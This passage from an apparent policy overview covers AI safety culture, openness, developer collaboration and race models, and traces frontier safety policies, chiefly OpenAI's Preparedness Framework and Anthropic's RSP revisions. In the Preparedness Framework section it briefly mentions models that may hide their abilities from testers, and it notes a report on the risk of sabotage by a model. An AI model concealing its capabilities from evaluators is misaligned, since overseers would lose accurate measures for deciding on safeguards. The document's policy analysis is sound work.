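# Policies for safety culture, openness and collaboration in AI development, and for putting safety techniques ahead of more powerful systems

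## Safety culture, openness, collaboration and the order of progress

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, known as frontier developers, compete for customers, investment and staff, which tends to reward whoever releases a more capable system first. Testing a system thoroughly takes time and money, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Companies, legislatures and researchers have proposed or tried several ways to correct this imbalance: promises to hold back, laws on disclosure and audit, protected reporting of failures, joint testing by rivals, restricted release, public money for safety research and, most recently, a slowdown in the automation of AI research. Four ideas recur in nearly all of them: safety culture, openness, collaboration between developers, and deliberately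 developing protective technologies first.

### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a report on the Chernobyl accident. It soon became common in writing on nuclear plants, but there was no settled view of what it meant or how to tell whether a plant had it. The panel addressed both questions in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defined it as the qualities and attitudes, both of an organisation and of the people in it, that make the safety of nuclear plants "an overriding priority" and give each safety issue as much attention as its importance demands. By 2016 the agency had widened the definition to cover protection and safety in general. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a radiation-protection glossary entry, gives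 this wider version. More simply, safety culture means the shared habits by which an organisation gives safety its due weight even when nobody is checking.

The panel divided safety culture into two parts. Management supplies a framework: a stated policy, clear responsibilities, enough money and staff, and an internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior managers. Employees have to respond to that framework with a questioning attitude, care and a readiness to pass on information. The panel insisted on the second part because it thought good practices were not enough if people applied them "mechanically".

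The panel also expected every operator to reply "But this is what we do already", so it listed signs that an observer could check, such as whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, whether bonuses depend on output alone, how long safety equipment stays out of service, and whether workers report errors that had no apparent consequences. The panel thought managers should discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that teaches people to hide their mistakes.

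Compliance is different, because a company can meet a stated rule without caring whether the rule achieves its purpose. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety. The subsystem in the MAX differed in important ways, and pilots were not told about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Business pressure had suppressed much of the work that would have tested Boeing's safety argument.

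Safety engineers rate an organisation's safety culture on a scale that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes. It runs from "pathological", where people blame each other and deny problems, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive stages to "generative", where staff look for hidden weaknesses before these cause an accident. A developer with flawless paperwork might still be only in the middle of the scale, so the paper recommends that auditors examine culture as well as policies. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the IAEA visits sites to review documents and procedures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites researchers who want safety culture audits to become common practice among AI developers too.

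The limited evidence on AI companies comes mostly from their own documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded what twelve developers had published about managing severe risks, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture. A score of 50% required little. xAI received one for a commitment to possibly survey its employees about future developments in AI, and Anthropic received one for compulsory information security training. The grades measure what companies published, so a careful company that published little detail would score badly.

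The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter on commercial aviation, draws on the psychologist James Reason, who emphasised what an organisation "has" and "does" more than what it "is", meaning the assumptions its members share. On this view, policy may be able to help create a safety culture even though laws cannot dictate attitudes, because they can require reporting channels and review boards.

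In 2023, the researcher David Manheim gave several reasons to expect that AI will struggle to build a safety culture. Safety cultures usually rest on agreement about the dangers, which AI lacks. People also pay more attention to safety when failures happen around them or could hurt them, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on someone else. In other fields, routines such as checklists and drills maintain safety habits, but these routines deal with known, present hazards, and many AI risks are unknown or not yet present.

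Manheim's other reasons concern the industry's origins. AI took its norms from academic researchers, who value openness and seldom consider what harm a result might do, and from start-ups, which value speed. Established norms are hard to change. Airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals know that a safety failure can halt everything, but Manheim saw no comparable understanding at AI companies. He also did not see them hiring people who care about safety culture, and even managers who want such a culture need staff who want it too. He recommended structured risk analysis, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and audits, but said that audits help most at companies that already take safety seriously. At other companies, an audit can at least make the neglect common knowledge.

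Kroll and colleagues are less inclined to treat AI as special. They find familiar preconditions of disaster, such as constant rush, weak internal controls and a rule of "no bad news", throughout the technology industry. They also reject talk of risk from hypothetical future AI because they think it distracts from harms in systems people already use. Many writers of frontier safety policies worry about exactly those future systems. So Manheim's first point holds even among people who agree that culture matters, because they disagree about which risks it should address.

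### Openness

People use the word "open" for at least five different things a developer can do. It can publish research that explains how a system or training method works. It can release a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and modify the model. It can publish information about risks and safeguards, including which dangerous capabilities it tested for, what it found and what protections it added. It can share that information only with a government. And it can disclose incidents in which something went wrong or nearly did.

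Published research helps everyone, including rivals and adversaries. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work out of the open literature, and American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber. Open weights are harder still to control because nobody can recall them once they are released. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s when it tried to control the export of strong encryption and, according to Sandberg, found that code spread too easily to contain.

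Information about risks and safeguards gives away much less, and outsiders depend on it more. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that without it, outsiders can hardly verify a developer's safety claims or settle who should pay when harm occurs. Disclosure to government alone has a long history outside AI. Under the American Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, for example, the government can keep a patent secret if publication would harm national security. A company can report only the incidents its employees tell it about, and the National Academies stress that employees will speak up only if they trust that they won't be punished for honest mistakes.

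A developer can decide separately whether to share its model weights, its safety findings, its detailed test results and its reports of incidents. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives useful help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. It could keep the weights private, announce that it had found the problem and blocked such requests, give the detailed test results only to a government agency, and later report that a user had got past the block. A second company could release the weights of a similar model and say nothing about its tests. Software engineers would usually call the second company more open, although the first has shared more of the information that matters to a regulator.

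### Collaboration

Collaboration between developers means that companies work together on safety while still competing over products. They may warn each other of threats, test one another's models, agree on a common standard or hold back systems at the same time. Collaboration does not require openness towards the public, since rivals can exchange test results in confidence. The 1991 nuclear report recommended that governments encourage international exchanges on safety and minimise the commercial and political obstacles to them. In AI, one such obstacle is competition law, under which an agreement between rivals to keep a product off the market may be illegal.

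Competition is the usual reason for wanting collaboration, but Sandberg describes a problem that calls for it even if every developer means well, the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose an action is harmful on balance, such as releasing an organism into the environment, and any single actor can take it. If each actor decides for itself and has an independent chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one of *n* actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 5%, that chance is about 40% with ten actors and 79% with thirty. AI developers share methods and staff, so their errors are probably not independent and the true figures would be lower. Either way, the remedy is for actors to pool what they know, which improves their estimates, and to coordinate so that they can wait for each other.

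The effect is reversed for helpful actions. A safety project that deserves money can get it if just one funder recognizes its value, even if most don't.

### Differential technology development

The fourth idea is differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a proposal for governments and funders. Its model case was climate change, where the world has tried to bring forward low-emission technologies instead of simply forbidding the old ones. The paper separates technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it.

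| Type | What it does | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Coal-fired power station |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology to make it less harmful | Carbon capture fitted to the power station |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk without modifying the risky technology | Encryption that a quantum computer cannot break |
| Substitute | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Solar power |

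The boundaries are blurry. Sandberg counts seat belts as defensive because they leave the basic car alone, but one could equally call them a modification of the car.

Solar power shows that a deliberate push can advance a technology. Early panels were far too expensive to compete, but sustained investment led their price to fall by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to roughly 11% of its original level.

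Attempts to hold a technology back have a more mixed record. Sandberg's survey of past bans finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and portable, the incentives to get it are strong, and many parties have a say. Frontier AI has features of both kinds. Training a model takes enormous data centres, which a government can find, but the finished model is a portable file that a great many people want.

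The idea requires someone to judge in advance which technologies protect and which endanger. Sandberg concedes that this works poorly for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and indirect, and this weakness matters particularly for AI. *Differential technological development*, a page of extracts on the subject, reproduces Bostrom's list of technologies with wide potential to reduce risk. The list includes surveillance, which many people would consider dangerous. People can also disagree about the right order. Some argue that a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would help people manage nanotechnology and engineered diseases, so delaying it for long carries its own risk. Sandberg reports this argument and regards it as unsettled.

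A protective technology also does little good if its users resent it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces disliked the locks, and installation lagged for years. According to one account that Sandberg cites, someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

### What governments can do, and how to judge it

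Governments can act in five ways. They can gather reports of failures and circulate the lessons, as aviation's reporting system does. They can fund AI safety research, as Britain does. They can impose requirements, as California's disclosure law and Europe's code of practice do. They can limit what companies build or how fast, as the 2026 pacing proposals would have them do for automated AI research. And they can bring other governments or rival companies together, as they have through the AI safety institutes and the US–China channel. Companies' safety policies, tests of one another's models and release decisions show how far developers go when the law doesn't require it.

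Three questions apply to all of these policies. The first is whether the policy changes incentives, so that a manager who delays a release for safety is rewarded, or at least not penalized. The nuclear panel made the same point when it objected to rewarding plant staff for output alone. The second is whether outsiders can check that a company is following the policy, since every company will say it already does. The third is whether a developer will keep to the policy after a rival releases something better, and what happens to the other developers if one does not.

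## What models of a technology race predict

Economists began to model races for patents around 1980. In those models, the main loss is the money that unsuccessful firms spend on research. Models of an AI race add the risk of a disaster that harms every competitor and is more likely if the winner skimped on precautions. Many of these models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

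### A race between two teams

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

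Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about that much. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore overtakes only if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

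The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If Δ/*e* is 1 or higher, the leader can take every precaution. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make overtaking worth just under 0.2. Staying behind is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the leader had chosen 0.6, overtaking would have been worth just under 0.4 and staying behind only 0.3.

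The same formula gives the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity:

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions, even if they dislike each other only slightly.

The race leaves both teams worse off. In the first example, the leader gets 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both had taken every precaution, the leader would still have won, and the result would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. Neither team can reach that result alone, because a follower facing a fully careful leader would rather overtake and get 0.8 than stay behind and get 0.5.

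### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling µ. When µ is high, skill decides the race, and when it is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. They then compare three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

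| Race | No team knows | Each knows its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance helps because a team can't tell when cutting corners would benefit it. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), which is 1 in the first row of the table.

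When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks. This is dangerous mainly when every team is weak, because otherwise a strong and careful team wins. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close race between the top two teams. Either situation can therefore be safer than the other.

The result does not support secrecy in general, because the model only considers information about who is ahead. Disclosure laws mostly cover test results, safeguards and accidents, which the model leaves out. A developer that announces a large jump in performance may frighten its rivals into hurrying, but nothing in the model suggests that publishing its safety tests would do the same. Developers also publish performance scores with nearly every release, so complete ignorance is no longer an option, and the realistic choice is between partial and full knowledge of rivals.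 Which is safer depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs.

Later models also give mixed results. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) describes how a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. In the paper's own model, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

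*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two models from 2026 that move further from the original. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a deliberate limit on their speed, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is keeping to it. In the 2013 model, by contrast, ignorance of capabilities was the safest condition.

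### When developers can cooperate

In the two-team race, each team would be cautious if it could count on the other to be cautious too. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask what would let the two sides count on each other. They describe two companies that can each develop AI responsibly ("cooperate") or not ("defect").

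Call the value of mutual cooperation *a*, of cooperating alone *b*, of defecting against a company that cooperates *c*, and of mutual defection *d*. If a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five terms gives one factor that makes cooperation more likely.

| Factor | What has to change | What could change it |
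|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Outside visitors, explained release decisions |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Joint research, customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Shared solutions to safety problems, the same customers |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | Fines, liability for harm |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Fines and liability again, a better understanding of the dangers |

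Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4. A company should then cooperate only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Raising *a* or *b* by 2, or lowering *c* or *d* by 2, reduces that threshold to one-half. But if *c* rises to 12, so that defecting against a cooperative rival is worth more than mutual cooperation, even a company certain that its rival will cooperate does better by defecting. Building trust would then work only after something else, such as the law, had made defecting less attractive than cooperating.

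The history of industry self-regulation fits this. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme run by American chemical companies, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. The pharmaceutical industry also rewards speed, yet its companies don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive for the companies that cause them.

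Each company's trust depends on the other's, so a rise or fall in trust can reinforce itself. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies open up in small steps, so that neither can gain much by cheating at any one step. They also admit that their two options are too simple, since companies can cooperate by degrees or neglect safety without meaning to, and it may not be clear whether one of them has broken an agreement.

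Another approach is to share the winner's profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the Armstrong model to include a promise by developers to give away part of any extraordinary profits. If losing companies received some of the money, losing would bother them less, which in the model means lower enmity. In the worked example, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. The winning company would have to keep its promise once it held the profits.

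### Why cheaper safety may not reduce the risk

Developers often speak of a safety tax, the speed, money or performance they give up to make a system safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models this tax mathematically. A developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Safety rises with the computing power *X* used for it, in proportion to *X*^α, and falls as performance *p* rises, in proportion to *p*^(−θ). If α and θ are both 0.5, a developer that doubles performance must also double the computing power it uses for safety to remain as safe as before.

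In a 2022 model by Trager, Bova and colleagues, funding research that lowers this tax may achieve nothing. Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned their work into an interactive tool, explains that a company can use a safety breakthrough either to lower risk at its planned performance or to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. Competition pushes it towards the second choice. Economists call this risk compensation, and the standard example is a driver who goes faster after getting a seat belt.

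The effect of a safety improvement depends on how much the company was holding back. If it already builds the most powerful system it can, it can't trade the added safety for more performance, so every improvement reduces risk. If fear of an accident was restraining it, it may respond to small improvements by building more powerful systems, which can cancel the benefit. Total risk then falls only once safety is easy enough to achieve that the company reaches its technical limit. Safety research may therefore do the most good at the most reckless companies. Total risk can even rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice. It requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins.

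Even without rivals, a developer can respond to more safety work by choosing a more capable system. The essay *notes on risk compensation* models one developer that chooses a capability *C* after others have done an amount *S* of safety work. The chance of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*). The developer values survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* measures how much it prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe. It maximizes the product of the two by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, provided *S* is larger than *k*.

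With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the developer chooses a capability of 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. When the safety work, *S*, doubles to 4, the developer raises capability to 3 and the chance of survival falls to 47%. If the developer could not build anything above a capability of 1, the same doubling would raise the chance of survival to 78%.

These figures depend heavily on the formula, and the essay takes no firm view on how large the effect is for AI. One possible example it gives is that training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. A reader objected that AI developers are not holding back much for safety, so there is little restraint to lose. The author agreed that this was true for now but expected it to change as systems become more dangerous. The reader also pointed out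 that much safety research measures danger and helps people agree on it. Such work could increase restraint, especially in a developer that would otherwise have underestimated the risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models rivalry between states. In the model, making the riskiest technologies safer when states are not yet using them can help less than expected, or even increase the danger, because states respond by taking more risks. The model also qualifies the Armstrong result that close races are the most dangerous. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds off unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety to win, and the shared danger falls once it has caught up.

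### An experiment with people

All of these results depend on assumptions about what competitors want and how well they calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had gone furthest won 100 units of money. A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk grew with the share of their choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

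Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. People still chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han's main preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a 90% maximum chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict the choice. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. When the two players were level and the player had last chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after an Unsafe move by the opponent.

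The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, those who were ahead made fewer Unsafe choices, but the result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. Fernández Domingos and Han also say that their figures show associations and cannot establish that one move caused the next. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people treat a shared danger. The experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads from one player to another more than it supports the exact mathematics of the race, and that idea matters for the cooperation factors.

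### Where AI in 2026 differs from the models

The biggest difference between the Armstrong model and AI development in 2026 is that the model's race ends for good when one team wins, whereas real companies keep releasing new AI models and overtaking one another. Askell and colleagues anticipated such a perpetual race. It still rewards speed if being ahead is valuable, but companies that compete repeatedly can punish a broken promise or return a favour, so cooperation should be easier than in a single contest. If AI systems began to design their own successors with little human help, a small lead might grow quickly, making the race more like a single contest.

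The Armstrong model also counts only the winner's safety. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) shows why that is too simple. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders use the same savings to build more capable models, so they tend to stay ahead, but smaller developers later reach the abilities that the leaders had first. An agreement among the leaders may therefore allow time to prepare defences without permanently preventing others from developing a dangerous ability.

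The model also assumes that each team knows how dangerous its system is and suffers the full harm if it fails. Companies cannot yet measure the risk that precisely, and they disagree about it. Much of the harm from a disaster would also fall on outsiders, so a real company has less reason to be cautious than a team in the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats this harm to outsiders as a separate problem from rivalry and from impatience about the future. Of the three, a truce between companies would address only rivalry.

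Finally, safety does not always slow development. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe. A careful company may win where customers can tell which product is safer. They can judge whether a chatbot is reliable much more easily than whether it would help someone make a weapon, so the race models fit the rarer and more severe risks better.

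### Predictions to test

Despite these differences, the models make four predictions about real policies:

1. Developers will weaken their safety commitments mainly when a capable rival is close behind or has just moved ahead. If they weaken them just as often with a comfortable lead, rivalry is not the main cause.
2. Commitments that rivals or regulators can check, and that cost something to break, will last longer than those that depend on goodwill.
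3. Cheaper safeguards will lead developers to release more powerful systems sooner, unless a rule or a technical limit stops them. Total risk may then stay the same even though each safeguard works.
4. Announcements of a large gain in capability will lead rivals to shorten their testing, while the publication of safety results and incidents will not.

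## Company promises to hold back: frontier safety policies from 2023 to 2026

In a frontier safety policy, an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed. Most of these policies make if-then commitments. If a model shows a specified ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it continues work on the model or releases it. In terms of the race models, a company that makes such a promise offers to cooperate without knowing whether its rivals will.

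### How an if-then commitment works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a five-step commitment about hacking, which the company had to apply to a new model called Astra in August 2026.

1. OpenAI sets a threshold. It tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines a High and a Critical level for each. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.
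2. OpenAI tests the model during development and again before release. If a model may be hiding its abilities, the testers must find a way round this or assume a cautious upper estimate.
3. OpenAI matches safeguards to the result. At the High level, it must have protections against misuse before it releases the model to the public. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards even while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release.
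4. If the safeguards do not exist, work stops. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what would be enough at the Critical level, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified this.
5. Someone decides. A group of senior employees, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

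Everyone who takes part in the decision works for OpenAI or sits on its board. OpenAI also writes the standard for ending a halt, although its framework separately requires that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic liked the new version's clearer structure and its attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

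### What the policies have in common

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The March 2025 edition lists the same twelve, so the changes between the two editions come from companies revising their policies.

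| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 9 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
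| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

Every company reserved the right to change its policy, and a third gave no conditions for halting development. Naver, Amazon and xAI promised only to hold back releases, which would not help if a model were dangerous inside the company or someone stole it. Only seven companies promised to test for a model's full abilities, and a threshold gives little protection if the tests underestimate those abilities.

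METR counts whether a policy contains an element but does not grade the element's strength. Its December figures also include Anthropic among the companies that promised to halt development, but Anthropic rewrote that promise two months later.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) modeled its AI Safety Levels on those that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 covered systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting independently. Anthropic put off defining the higher levels. It promised to pause the training of more capable models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements of the corresponding level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming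 the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would also measure the risk of its models against a world without other companies' language models. It wrote that a catastrophic risk from those companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

However, Anthropic's policy always included an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then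 press the American government to act.

In October 2024, Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses, which it still lists beside the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, and so might have underestimated the model's abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. It promised to track compliance better, but also extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

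The policy led to new safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying Level 3 protections, including programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy made it develop these programs and that the cost was reasonable. In the same month, it narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic justified the change by saying that misuse by the public was more likely than theft by the few employees able to steal a model.

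### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, but stronger ones, such as security that could stop most state-backed attackers from stealing a model, are now recommendations to the industry.

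Anthropic's main reason is the one that the race models would suggest. If one developer paused while others went on, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen". In an accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
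- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so the public agreement about danger that Anthropic had hoped for did not follow.
- No company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described a level of security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern models powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically.

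| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
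| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a leader with a comfortable margin has room to be cautious. The model predicts the most danger when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, but Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. In April, after readers asked about this, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where it had not promised to. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* goes a little further and states that the company "would strongly consider" doing so, though neither statement obliges it to pause.

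Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company will publicly grade itself on. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company must explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If the argument depends heavily on rivals being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. A report needs review by outside experts only if it covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review, and Anthropic has needed its approval for the choice of reviewers.

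The threshold for automated AI research shows how much room for judgement these policies leave. Under its old policy, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks once a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, with its models approaching the old threshold, Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of the policy and kept only a higher one, AI that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In July it added that a model would not cross this threshold if AI progress as a whole was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants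 to catch the start of rapid self-improvement and has found this difficult to define.

### What the critics said

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the new version. They thought that without the pledge Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious, and a report that admits high risk while justifying release would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

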